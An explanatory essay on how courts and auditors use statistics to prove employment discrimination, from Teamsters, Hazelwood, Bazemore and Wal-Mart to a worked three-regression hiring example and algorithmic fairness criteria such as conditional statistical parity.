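In Teamsters v. United States (1977), the government sued a trucking company, T.I.M.E.-D.C., and the drivers' union. In March 1971 the company had 6,472 employees, of whom 5% were Black and 4% had Spanish surnames. Of its 1,828 line drivers, who hauled freight long distances, only eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The company had hired all eight Black drivers after the lawsuit began. Most of its other minority employees worked in lower-paid city operations and serviceman jobs. Government witnesses also described more than forty incidents, such as the company ignoring minority applicants' requests or misleading them about the requirements.

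The company replied that statistics alone can never prove a pattern of discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument and noted that the government had also presented other evidence. But it cautioned that statistics can be rebutted like any other evidence and that their usefulness depends on the surrounding facts. The company's better argument was that staff turnover had been low since Title VII took effect in 1965, so the mostly white roster reflected earlier hiring. The Court thought this would have been forceful if the company had hired almost nobody since 1965, but the company had continued to hire many line drivers, almost all of them white.

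The company and the union also argued that the government had to make out a McDonnell Douglas case for every worker it wanted to help. The Court disagreed, saying that the four elements of the 1973 prima facie case were never the only way to begin. A plaintiff must first offer enough evidence to infer that a decision was discriminatory, and proof of a general policy can support that inference for many decisions at once. The Court divided cases about a general policy into two stages.

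At the liability stage, the government has to show that discrimination was the employer's "standard operating procedure", not just isolated incidents. It does not have to prove that each person it wants to compensate was a victim. The employer can then try to show that the government's statistics are inaccurate or insignificant. For example, it might show that the imbalance dates from before the law applied, or that it made too few decisions for a court to infer a regular practice. If the employer fails, the judge can order it to change its practices without any further evidence from the government.

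At the remedial stage, the court decides who should receive individual relief, such as a job or seniority. The government only has to show that a person applied unsuccessfully while the policy was in force. The court then presumes that the rejection was discriminatory, and the employer has to prove a lawful reason for it. This burden of persuasion is much heavier than the employer's burden of production at step two of McDonnell Douglas. The Supreme Court justified the heavier burden by the first-stage finding that the employer followed a discriminatory policy, which gives reason to suspect its individual decisions.

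The presumption covers only people who applied. The Court recognised that discrimination also deters people from applying, and compared the company's conduct to a "Whites only" sign on the hiring office door. But people who had not applied still had to prove that they would have applied if the company had not discriminated. The Court rejected the government's argument that a worker's willingness to transfer now was enough proof, because the transfer on offer came with years of backdated seniority, whereas a new line driver normally started at the bottom, with the worst runs and the least protection from layoffs.

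### Hazelwood: 15 teachers out of 405

Four weeks after Teamsters, the U.S. Supreme Court addressed how to measure a pattern of discrimination in Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977). The Hazelwood district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, hired its first Black teacher in 1969. Its principals had almost unlimited discretion in hiring and gave weight to qualities such as "personality, disposition, appearance, poise". By the 1973 school year, 22 of its 1,231 teachers were Black. The trial judge saw nothing suspicious because only about 2% of the district's pupils were Black. The Supreme Court held that he should have compared the racial makeup of Hazelwood's teachers with that of the qualified teachers in the labor market from which it hired.

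Title VII did not apply to public employers until March 24, 1972, and Hazelwood had hired much of its staff before then. The Court therefore looked at the 405 teachers Hazelwood had hired for the 1972 and 1973 school years, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black.

The parties disagreed over which labor market to use. The government used St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis together, where 15.4% of teachers were Black in the 1970 census. Hazelwood wanted to exclude the city, whose school system was trying to keep its teaching staff half Black. In the county alone, 5.7% of teachers were Black.

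To compare the hires with either pool, the Court used a method from Castaneda v. Partida, a case about grand juries in Texas that it had decided earlier that year. The method treats each hire as a random draw from the pool. If n is the number of hires and p is the Black share of the pool, then

expected number of Black hires = n × p

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation measures how far the number of Black teachers hired would typically differ from the expected number by chance, much as a standard error does for a regression coefficient. For the larger pool, the expected number is 405 × 0.154, or 62.4, and the standard deviation is the square root of 405 × 0.154 × 0.846, or 7.3. Hazelwood hired 47.4 fewer Black teachers than expected, which is 47.4 / 7.3, or 6.5 standard deviations. For the county alone, the expected number is 23.1, the standard deviation is 4.7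 and the shortfall is 8.1 teachers, or 1.7 standard deviations.

| Comparison pool | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Actual | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and city | 15.4% | 62.4 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Hypothetical pool in between | 10% | 40.5 | 15 | 4.2 |
| St. Louis County alone | 5.7% | 23.1 | 15 | 1.7 |

In Castaneda, the Court had said that for large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes it doubtful that the choices were random with respect to race. By that measure, Hazelwood's hiring looks highly suspicious compared with the first pool but could plausibly be due to chance compared with the last. The Court did not choose between the pools but sent the case back for the trial judge to decide, among other things, how far the city's policy had changed the racial mix of its teachers, whether it had drawn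 away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred jobs outside it.

Hazelwood needed nearly all of the city left out of the hiring pool, because the shortfall would reach two standard deviations if the pool were 6.1% Black and three if it were 7.7% Black. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, noted that some other school districts in the county had faculties that were about 10% Black. He also noted that a third of Hazelwood's new teachers had been living in the city when it hired them, which makes it hard to leave the city out entirely.

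Stevens also made a more basic objection. Even against the county figure, Hazelwood had hired fewer than two thirds of the expected number of Black teachers. A shortfall that might be due to chance does not show that an employer hired fairly, so he did not see how it could help Hazelwood rebut the government's other evidence. That evidence included 16 rejected Black applicants who, in the appeals court's view, had each made out a McDonnell Douglas case that Hazelwood failed to answer. Justice William Brennan, who joined the majority, agreed with Stevens on this point. They were right about the statistics. A difference of less than two standard deviations could be due to chance, but moderate discrimination among 405 hires could easily produce it too.

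One of Stevens's law clerks calculated that random selection from the county pool would produce so large a disparity only about 5% of the time. That figure matches the chance of a shortfall that large. The usual test also counts the chance of an equally large surplus, which nearly doubles the figure. The clerk's result is therefore consistent with the Court's finding of a disparity of less than two standard deviations, since two is the usual cutoff for the 5% level.

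Census figures on working teachers are only a rough guide to who was available. *Estimating the demographic mix* (1981) used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to show that employers hire many people who were previously unemployed or outside the labor force. A benchmark that counts only people with jobs therefore understates the share of women and minorities available for new jobs, by an amount that varies between occupations. For a school district, this benchmark would leave out new graduates. In 1973, 60% of the graduating class at the city's teachers' college was Black.

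Data on the race of actual applicants would avoid much of this guesswork. The Court said such data would be very relevant, but the parties disagreed about whether the records contained it. Applicant data can also be misleading, as the Court had recognized in Teamsters. If an employer's reputation keeps Black candidates from applying, the applicant pool will include too few of them, and the employer will look fairer than it is.

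### Bazemore: what a missing factor does to a regression

The Hazelwood calculation compares hires with a pool but does not control for differences between the people in the pool. In Bazemore v. Friday (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on regressions that controlled for such differences. Until August 1965, the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, which advised farmers and households, ran separate white and Black branches and paid its Black employees less. Some of the salary differences remained after the branches merged.

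An official of the Service testified that four factors determined pay: education, tenure, job title and job performance. The government's expert ran regressions of salary on race and the first three factors. The estimated racial pay gap, adjusted for those factors, was $331 a year in 1974 and $395 in 1975, both statistically significant. By 1981 the gap was smaller and no longer significant. The appeals court ruled the regressions unacceptable as evidence because an appropriate one should include "all measurable variables thought to have an effect on salary level". It was particularly concerned that pay raises varied from county to county.

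The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard. It held that leaving out a variable normally affects a regression's weight, not its admissibility, although some regressions may be so incomplete that they are irrelevant. A plaintiff only has to prove that discrimination is more likely than not, and a regression that accounts for the major factors can help prove that. If courts required every measurable variable, an employer could defeat any regression by naming one it left out.

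A critic has to show that a factor could explain the racial gap in pay, not only that it affects pay. Counties contributed different amounts to salaries, so county did affect pay. But it could explain a racial gap only if Black employees worked disproportionately in the low-paying counties, and the government offered evidence that they did not. For example, if some counties paid $500 less and the share of Black employees working in them was ten percentage points higher than the share of white employees, county would account for roughly $50 of the gap. It would account for none of the gap if the shares were equal.

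Job performance was a more serious omission, since the trial judge thought it the most important factor in pay. The Service's own expert had tested its effect using a model like the government's. For 1975, he found a gap of $384, which rose to $475 when he added each employee's performance ranking. The trial judge did not mention this result. The larger figure is weak evidence, because adding the rankings left a fifth of the data missing and the expert could not explain the increase. Still, nothing in the record suggested that performance would make the gap disappear. The Court criticised the Service for declaring that many factors affect salaries without trying to show that accounting for them would eliminate the gap.

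Other evidence also supported the regressions. The Service's assistant director wrote that Black county professionals earned $800 to $1,100 less than white ones in 1970. The government also identified 29 Black employees who earned less than white colleagues in the same county whose positions and tenure were similar or lower. The Court thought this evidence made a strong case for the plaintiffs but left the final decision to the appeals court.

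Before Bazemore, a trial judge had taken a similar approach in a case about Black special agents working for the federal government. In its petition asking the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Department of Justice said the judge had dismissed its objections to a regression because they "were never empirically based". The judge had found that Black agents were 16% less likely than white agents to start at the higher of two pay grades. The Department argued that this finding did not account for whether the two groups were equally likely to have the specialised experience required for the higher grade. That objection is more substantial than a list of possible factors, because it names a formal requirement for the grade. Under the approach in Bazemore, the Department would still have needed evidence that Black agents met the requirement less often.

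Under Hazelwood, an employer can answer a claim about hiring by showing that the imbalance in its workforce dates from before the law applied. In Bazemore, the Court rejected this defense for pay gaps. It held that each paycheck that is smaller because of race is a new violation, even if the underpayment began before 1972.

### Wal-Mart: when an average is not enough

Private plaintiffs who want to use company-wide statistics usually have to bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. A judge must first certify the class, and the federal rules require the members' claims to share a common question. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes (2011) made certification much harder. Three women sought to represent about 1.5 million current and former female employees. They argued that Wal-Mart let local managers decide pay and promotions with little guidance, and that the managers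 used this discretion to favour men.

In Wal-Mart v. Dukes, the plaintiffs' statistician ran a separate regression for each of the company's regions, found that women earned less and won fewer promotions, and concluded that only discrimination could explain the gaps. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this did not prove a question common to the whole class. Justice Scalia's majority opinion noted that a few stores could be responsible for a whole region's gap. Suppose a region has ten stores of equal size, and women earn $1,000 less than similar men in one store and the same in the other nine. The regional regression will show a gap of about $100, which may be statistically significant, but nine tenths of the women will have no claim.

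Scalia added that even a gap in every store would not have been enough, because managers with discretion could have different reasons for their decisions and the plaintiffs had not identified a company policy that connected those decisions. The plaintiffs also had few sworn statements from employees for a class of that size. They offered about 120, or one for every 12,500 class members, whereas the government in Teamsters had offered about one for every eight.

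Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that the regressions had controlled for job performance, length of service and store, and that the discretion itself was the common practice. Her point about the controls answers only part of the objection. Controlling for store compares men and women who work in the same place, but still produces one average across all the stores. Measuring how widespread the gap was would require a separate estimate for each store, and many stores would have had too few employees for a reliable one. Her point about discretion is stronger, because a company that knows its managers produce the same gap everywhere and leaves the system in place has itself chosen to let the gap continue.

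All nine justices agreed that the class could not claim back pay through the type of class action the plaintiffs had chosen. The lower court had planned to try a sample of the women's claims and use a formula to apply the result to the rest. The Supreme Court ruled that Wal-Mart was entitled to defend individual decisions, as employers can at the second stage of Teamsters.

The ruling concerned class certification and left Bazemore's rule on incomplete regressions in place. The EEOC can still sue over a pattern or practice without certifying a class. Private plaintiffs, however, need a regression that matches the level at which the employer makes its decisions. A gap across one manager's department, or across everyone subject to the same pay formula, is more useful to them than a larger gap across thousands of independent managers.

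### Statistics in one worker's case

Workers who sue without a class generally cannot use the Teamsters presumption. In Chin v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey (2012), the Second Circuit denied it to a group of Asian American police officers who had sued as individuals, and several other appeals courts agree. Such workers can still use statistics as evidence within the McDonnell Douglas steps, but they keep the burden of persuasion throughout.

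Judges disagree about how much statistics can prove. In *Barbara Davis v. Joseph A. Califano*, a woman who had been passed over for promotion relied on statistics for her prima facie case. A dissenting judge would have ruled against her because he thought the figures were not detailed enough for such highly skilled positions and that, in any case, she had not shown she was qualified. The second objection is hard to answer with any workforce statistic, because a shortage of women in senior posts does not show that a particular woman could do the work.

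Hazelwood shows why courts are cautious about using group statistics to prove one worker's case. With the larger pool, the calculation implies that fair hiring would have produced about 47 more Black teachers, but it doesn't identify them, and the district turned down more than two thousand applications in the first of the two years alone. Statistics are stronger evidence in one worker's case if they cover the same manager, job and period. But a narrower comparison includes fewer decisions, so it has less power to rule out chance.

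### Advice to judges on regression

Judges weighing this evidence can consult the nonbinding *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, publishes it jointly with the National Academies. The fourth edition covers regression in its *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025). That chapter succeeds the 2011 edition's *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, in which the economist Daniel Rubinfeld noted that courts saw regression most often in cases about race and sex discrimination, antitrust and class certification.

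In 2011, Rubinfeld advised starting with the precise question in dispute and choosing variables to suit it. He accepted that no regression can include everything, since some factors are impossible to measure and others make little difference. But omitting a major factor that is correlated with the variable of interest is dangerous, because the regression may attribute that factor's effect to race or sex. The same distinction decided the argument about counties in Bazemore.

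He also advised judges to ask whether an effect is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, and whether it persists under reasonable changes to the model. A gap that disappears when the analyst drops a few unusual employees deserves less weight than one that remains. He recommended that the parties exchange their data and methods before trial so that each side can run these checks.

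## Translating the three steps into three regressions

An auditor can follow the order of a McDonnell Douglas case by running three regressions. The first measures the raw gap between groups. The second adds the employer's stated reasons as control variables and measures the adjusted gap. The third tests the reasons themselves. In Burdine, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the legal steps serve "progressively to sharpen the inquiry" into intent, and each regression likewise makes a narrower comparison than the one before it.

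Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and passes some of them on to interviews. It says that it wants people with a trade certificate, which 350 of the A applicants and 150 of the B applicants hold. Recruiters can waive this requirement, and they reject some certificate holders on other grounds. The screening goes like this:

| | Group A passed | Group B passed |
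|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 280 of 350 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Without certificate | 60 of 150 (40%) | 70 of 350 (20%) |
| All applicants | 340 of 500 (68%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |

### Step one: the raw gap

The first regression contains only the protected attribute:

decision = a₀ + a₁ × A

Here "decision" equals 1 for applicants who passed and 0 for the rest, and "A" equals 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The coefficient a₀ is group B's pass rate, 38%, and a₁ is the raw gap, 30 points. The standard error of a₁ is about three points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

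The analyst also has to decide whom to include. In the 1973 version of the prima facie case, the plaintiff proves that there was an opening and that he was qualified for it, so the closest statistical counterpart covers only people who applied for an open job and met its minimum requirements. An employer could then call the certificate a minimum requirement. Dropping the 500 applicants without one would leave two groups that both pass at 80%, and the gap would disappear before the employer had given any reason. The certificate would become part of step one, which the plaintiff must prove, instead of step two, where the employer must at least produce evidence. In this example the employer passed 130 people without a certificate, so it can hardly call the certificate a minimum. In Green's case, the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to decide what an employer may use to measure qualifications,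 because the company accepted that he was qualified.

### Step two: the stated reason as a control

The second regression adds the certificate:

decision = b₀ + b₁ × A + b₂ × certificate

The adjusted gap, b₁, is 10 points, the average of a gap of zero among certificate holders and a gap of 20 points among everyone else. The two halves of the applicant pool carry equal weight because one has 350 A and 150 B applicants and the other has the reverse. The effect of the certificate, b₂, is 50 points, the average of a 40-point increase in the pass rate in group A and a 60-point increase in group B.

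In Ottaviani v. State University of New York (1989), a case that the National Academies' 2011 manual for judges quotes, the Second Circuit described how plaintiffs in sex discrimination cases typically use such regressions. They list the legitimate factors, use them to predict what each employee should have received, and compare the prediction with what she received. They can then argue that the remaining difference is the effect of discriminatory intent. The employer can use the same regression in its defense, and an early edition of the Federal Judicial Center's guide describes an employer using it to argue that salaries depend on education and experience.

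The results of the two regressions are linked by an identity:

raw gap = adjusted gap + (effect of the reason × group difference in the reason)

30 = 10 + (50 × 0.40)

The 0.40 is the difference between the 70% of A applicants and the 30% of B applicants who hold a certificate. The identity holds because a linear regression with a term for the group reproduces each group's average exactly. Group A's pass rate is b₀ + b₁ + 0.70 × b₂, or 23 + 10 + 35 = 68. Group B's is b₀ + 0.30 × b₂, or 23 + 15 = 38. Subtracting B's rate from A's gives the identity. If the employer states several reasons, each adds its effect multiplied by the difference between the groups on that reason.

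A reason can therefore explain part of a gap only if it affects the decision and the groups differ in it. In Bazemore, the employer had shown the first of these conditions for counties but not the second. The explained part can also be larger than the raw gap, which reverses the sign of what remains. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley for autumn 1973. Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had applied more often to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. Comparing men and women within each department showed a small but statistically significant gap in favour of women.

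The second regression has to include the protected attribute alongside the reason, or the reason will absorb some of the discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate this with an invented university where 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply:

| | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 120 of 800 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Computer science | 70 of 200 (35%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
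| All applicants | 19% | 41% |

Averaging the rates for men and women within each programme gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. Applied to each sex's choice of programme, these rates explain 12 points of the 22-point gap and leave 10 unexplained. An analyst who ignored sex would use the programmes' overall rates instead, 17% and 43%. Medicine would look harder to enter than it is, because most of its applicants are women and the university treats women worse. The explained part would rise to almost 16 points.

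An explained gap can still result from discrimination. If a training college had kept B applicants out, the 40-point difference in certificates would itself be a product of discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economic literature, describes how Bohren, Hull and Imas separate direct discrimination by the person making the decision from systemic discrimination that arises earlier in people's lives or in other settings. McDonnell Douglas concerns only the decision-maker, so an employer that applied its certificate rule evenly has not committed disparate treatment, even if the college discriminated.

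The identity is exact for linear regression but not for logistic regression. Suppose half of each group holds a certificate, so the certificate cannot explain any gap between the groups. In group A, 80% of holders and 50% of non-holders pass. In group B, 50% of holders and 20% of non-holders pass. The gap is 30 points with or without the control. But the odds ratio is 4 among holders and 4 among non-holders, and 3.4 for everyone together. An odds ratio can therefore change when an analyst adds a control that explains none of the gap, so comparing odds ratios before and after adding a control does not reliably show how much a reason explains.

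### Whose treatment is the standard?

The 20 points that the certificate explains depend on the 50-point effect, which mixes how the employer treated the two groups. Economists who study pay gaps often separate the groups using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. It fits one regression for each group, chooses one group's results as the reference, and calculates how the other group would have fared under them.

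If the employer had treated B applicants as it treated A applicants with the same certificate status, 52% of B applicants would have passed instead of 38%. The unexplained part is 14 points, or 70 more B applicants passing. If it had instead treated A applicants as it treated B applicants with the same certificate status, 62% of A applicants would have passed instead of 68%. The unexplained part is 6 points, or 30 fewer A applicants passing.

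| Standard of treatment | Explained by the certificate | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's pass rates | 16 points | 14 points |
| One regression for both groups | 20 points | 10 points |
| Group B's pass rates | 24 points | 6 points |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. If recruiters normally waive the certificate for four applicants in ten and were stricter with group B, the 14 points measure what group B lost. If they normally waive it for two in ten and favoured group A, the 6 points measure what group A gained. The data cannot show which practice was normal, although a recruiter's instructions might.

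The choice of reference group can even reverse the conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares the deaths of men and women in intensive care across 139 subsets of a hospital dataset. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher. With women as the reference, the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this difference. With men as the reference, it explained minus 0.7 points, meaning that men would have been expected to die slightly less often than women. Linear regression gave opposite signs for at least one of the two components in 27 of the 139 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant in only two. More flexible models gave opposite signs more often, and a pretrained neural network gave them in 76 subsets. Quintero and colleagues recommend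 always reporting the results with each group as the reference.

The explained part is less likely to change sign in a hiring case, because the employer would have to reward one group for the certificate and penalise the other for it, which would itself be striking evidence. The unexplained part can change sign more easily. Suppose certificate holders pass at 80% in group A and 90% in group B, while the rest pass at 40% and 30%. The unexplained part is 4 points against group B if group A's rates are the standard, and 4 points in its favour if group B's rates are. The single regression for both groups gives an adjusted gap of zero, although the employer treated applicants from the two groups differently whether or not they had the certificate.

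### Step three: testing the reason

The adjusted gap is a first test of the stated reason. In the original example, a gap of ten points remains after controlling for the certificate. This is more than three times the standard error, so the certificate does not fully account for the decisions. An employer will usually answer that it also had other reasons, and the analyst can add those to the regression if data exist. Choosing which ones to include is difficult, because leaving out a real reason or including a tainted one distorts the result.

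An interaction term provides a more precise test. It allows the effect of the reason to differ between groups:

decision = c₀ + c₁ × A + c₂ × certificate + c₃ × (A × certificate)

The coefficient c₁ is now the gap among applicants without a certificate, 20 points, and c₁ + c₃ is the gap among those with one, which is zero. The 20-point gap is about 4.4 times its standard error. Recruiters passed applicants without certificates at twice the rate in group A as in group B, which points to a waiver that favoured group A. Recruiters waived the requirement for 70 B applicants and only 60 A applicants, which the employer might cite in its defence, but more than twice as many B applicants needed the waiver.

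The legal basis for this test is in the 1973 opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed McDonnell Douglas to refuse to rehire people who had disrupted its business, "but only if this criterion is applied alike to members of all races". The Court said Green could win by showing that the company's reason was a pretext or was "discriminatory in its application". The second description covers a real rule that managers enforce against one group and relax for another. Green tried to prove this by using evidence about white strikers to compare a handful of people, and an interaction term makes the same comparison with hundreds.

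The test needs a lot of data. With 100 applicants in the same proportions, the 20-point gap would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. An analyst who tries twenty interactions should expect about one to be significant at the 5% level by chance, so it matters whether the plaintiff named the suspicious waiver before looking at the results. The analyst also cannot tell from an interaction why the groups fared differently. If the recruiters waived the certificate for people with ten years' experience, and more A applicants had that experience, the pattern could be innocent. A written waiver policy or the recruiters' notes would help distinguish this explanation from discrimination.

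The last test is whether the reason predicts what the employer says it predicts. Suppose the recruiters in the example now pass 20% of the applicants without a certificate in both groups. Group A's pass rate falls to 62% and group B's stays at 38%, so the raw gap is 24 points. The certificate adds 60 points to the pass rate in each group, and the groups' certificate rates differ by 40 points, which accounts for the whole gap (60 × 0.40 = 24). The adjusted gap and the interaction are therefore both zero. But these figures don't show why the employer requires a certificate. They would be the same if certificate holders were the best workers, if the requirement were an old habit, or if a manager had chosen it because few B applicants could meet it.

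To learn more, the analyst needs evidence from after the decision, such as job performance. Suppose the employer hired all 500 people who passed, and 72% of the 400 certificate holders and 70% of the 100 others earned good reviews. The difference is two points with a standard error of about five, so the certificate may predict nothing, or it may be worth as much as ten points. The comparison is also biased against the certificate, because recruiters probably chose the 100 others for some other strength, and nobody knows how the people they rejected would have performed.

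Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) generalise this check in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. They first use everything the decision-maker knew to estimate how likely each person is to produce the desired result, such as repaying a loan. They then compare the groups while controlling only for that estimate. A certificate would count only to the extent that it predicts good work. They contrast this with the usual regression test for disparate treatment, which controls for every available factor except obvious stand-ins for the protected attribute.

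The economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler check, the outcome test. If a lender holds minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers it accepts should repay more often than the white ones. But Jung and colleagues show that the test can mislead. In their example, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone above 90% applies the same standard to both groups. Its Black borrowers still repay more often, 99% against 95%, so the outcome test would wrongly indicate a double standard.

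In a disparate impact case, a difference of two points would be poor evidence that the certificate is job related. In a disparate treatment case, an unwise rule can still be the employer's real reason, so a weak result only makes the employer's account harder to believe. Some reasons also cannot be tested. When the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Green's protest predicted irresponsible work, it called such a judgment "resistant to empirical proof" and accepted the company's reason as rational and neutral.

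### Conditional statistical parity

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have their own names for the first two regressions. Statistical parity means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, so that the raw gap is zero. Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates among people who are alike in certain legitimate factors. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, write it as

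E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

where X is what the decision-maker sees about a person, d(X) the decision, ℓ(X) the legitimate factors, g(X) the group, and E the average. Their subject is whether judges should detain defendants before trial, and their example is that Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions should face the same detention rate.

Conditional statistical parity is stricter than an adjusted gap of zero because it requires equal rates at every level of the legitimate factors, whereas the second regression only estimates an average gap across those levels. The case above, in which group B did better with certificates and worse without them, passes the regression test but fails conditional statistical parity. To check the condition for the certificate, an analyst needs to run the third regression and see whether c₁ and c₃ are both zero.

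In another respect the condition is weaker than the legal test, because it takes the list of legitimate factors as given. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that this lets a decision-maker game the system, and recommends that lawyers or experts in the field choose the factors. Under McDonnell Douglas the employer chooses its own reason, but the plaintiff may then attack it. An auditor who reports only conditional statistical parity accepts the employer's answer at step two without reaching step three. In the second version of the example, where recruiters waive the certificate equally, the employer fully satisfies the condition even though nobody has justified the certificate requirement.

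Developers can also build the condition into a model, but this creates a legal problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the most effective rule satisfying conditional statistical parity generally needs cutoffs that depend on both the legitimate factors and the group. An employer that used different score cutoffs for equally qualified A and B applicants would close the adjusted gap by treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

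### A formalisation from UK law

Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) argue in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that both kinds of parity ignore whether a model's predictions are wrong, which courts care about. Their framework follows UK law, which distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. It resembles disparate treatment, except that the claimant does not have to prove intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

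Sargeant and Magnusson start from the difference between the probability a model assigns to a person and that person's true probability:

error = estimated probability − true probability

A model satisfies conditional estimation parity if, among people with the same legitimate features, its average error is the same for every group. Suppose a screening model predicts that, among applicants without a certificate, 40% of group A and 20% of group B would do the job well. This violates conditional statistical parity. If those are the true rates, the model's average error is zero for both groups, so it satisfies conditional estimation parity. If the true rate is 30% in both groups, the model overestimates group A by ten points and underestimates group B by ten, so it fails both conditions. When the true rates are the same for every group, the two conditions are equivalent.

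Nobody observes true probabilities, as Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge. They apply their framework to a Finnish case in which a tribunal made its own judgment about creditworthiness. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same gender, age, first language and place of residence, and ignored his income. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman. The bank offered no evidence that average figures for an area indicated whether a particular resident would repay. The system also ranked Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers even after controls for legitimate factors, and the tribunal accepted no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between them. It prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine.

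The tribunal's questions about the bank's variables resemble the predictive test at step three. It accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, then asked whether each variable was relevant to repayment and whether the law allowed its use. Gender failed because EU law bars its use in pricing financial services, regardless of whether it predicts repayment.

The framework cannot simply replace McDonnell Douglas for a US audit. A US employer whose model underrates group B by accident has not committed disparate treatment, which requires intent, though it may face a disparate impact claim. Sargeant and Magnusson also overstate one contrast when they write that a legitimate reason can excuse disparate treatment in the United States, while UK law allows no justification for direct discrimination. At step two of McDonnell Douglas, an employer denies that it discriminated, rather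 than asking to be excused for it, by saying that it acted for a reason other than the protected attribute.

### Where the match fails

The legal first step does not require a disparity between groups. Certificate holders passed at the same rate in both groups, yet each of the 30 B applicants whom the recruiters rejected despite their certificates can make a prima facie case if the employer kept looking for people with the same qualifications. Since the Ames decision, so can the 70 rejected A applicants with certificates. The 30-point raw gap does not by itself give any B applicant a prima facie case, because she must still show that she was qualified. The raw gap fits a disparate impact claim better. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) observes that plaintiffs challenging automated systems generally open such a claim with a statistical disparity.

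At the second step, a manager's testimony that the certificate was the reason is enough, even if a ten-point gap remains in a regression that controls for the certificate. The regression requires much more, because the analyst needs data on the stated reason for every applicant. It can also make a reason that nobody used appear to explain part of the gap. If the recruiters never looked at certificates but favoured graduates of one college, most of whom held them, controlling for the certificate would still shrink the gap. The plaintiff would then need other evidence, such as the recruiters' testimony, to show that the certificate was not the real reason.

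Some reasons for rejecting an applicant apply to only one person. Suppose an analyst ran a regression on the mechanics who applied to McDonnell Douglas in July 1965 and added the variable "stalled his car outside the plant". If Green was the only applicant who had done so, the variable would fit his rejection perfectly, and the rest of the results would be the same as if the analyst had deleted him from the data. A regression cannot test a reason that does not vary among the other people in the data, but a court can compare Green with strikers who had never applied.

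In practice, the steps also overlap. Plaintiffs' experts usually include controls from the start instead of presenting a raw gap and waiting for the employer's reasons. The government's regressions in Bazemore, for example, included controls. A Stanford AI Lab blog post that matches the legal steps to machine learning research also puts comparisons with controls at step one, as part of the plaintiff's opening evidence.

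The certificate example also shows how much group proof and individual proof can differ. The recruiters rejected 280 of the 350 B applicants without a certificate. At group A's pass rate, 140 of the 350 would have passed instead of 70, so equal treatment would have helped 70 of the 280 rejected applicants, or one in four. The evidence that the recruiters treated the groups differently is strong, but any particular one of the 280 would more likely than not have been rejected anyway. Under Title VII's motivating-factor rule, a rejected applicant does not have to prove that she would have passed, but she must still persuade a jury that her group played a part in her own rejection. For that she would need evidence about her own application, such as a comparable A applicant whom the same recruiter let through.

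## Choosing the controls: missing reasons and suspect reasons

An analyst who controls for an employer's reasons has to decide which ones to include. Leaving out a genuine reason can make a fair employer look biased, while including a reason that is itself biased can hide discrimination.

### Leaving out a real reason

Omitted-variable bias is error in the adjusted gap caused by leaving out a legitimate reason. In the hiring example, a gap of 10 points between groups A and B remained after the analyst controlled for the trade certificate. Suppose the recruiters also favoured applicants with five years' experience, raising their pass rate by 20 points. Among applicants with the same certificate status, the share with that experience was 25 points higher in group A than in group B. Experience then accounts for 20 × 0.25 = 5 of the remaining 10 points, leaving 5 unexplained.

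If group B had been the more experienced group by the same margin, leaving out experience would have understated the gap, which would have been 15 points after controlling for it. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the missing factor helps applicants and on which group has more of it. In Bazemore, the estimated racial gap in pay grew when the employer's own expert added performance rankings, although critics of a regression usually assume that adding a missing factor will shrink the gap.

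An analyst with no data on a missing factor can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the gap. If the groups differ in experience by 25 points, experience would need to raise the pass rate by 40 points to explain the whole 10-point gap. That is almost as large as the effect of the certificate, which the employer named as its main reason. A factor that strong would probably have left some trace in the recruiters' instructions or notes.

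### Controlling for an unjustified reason

Included-variable bias is the opposite error, which occurs when the analyst controls for an unjustified factor. Ian Ayres, the Yale economist and law professor who named the problem, pointed out that controlling for the diploma in Griggs would hide the racial disparity at issue, because the regression would compare Black and white workers with the same diploma status.

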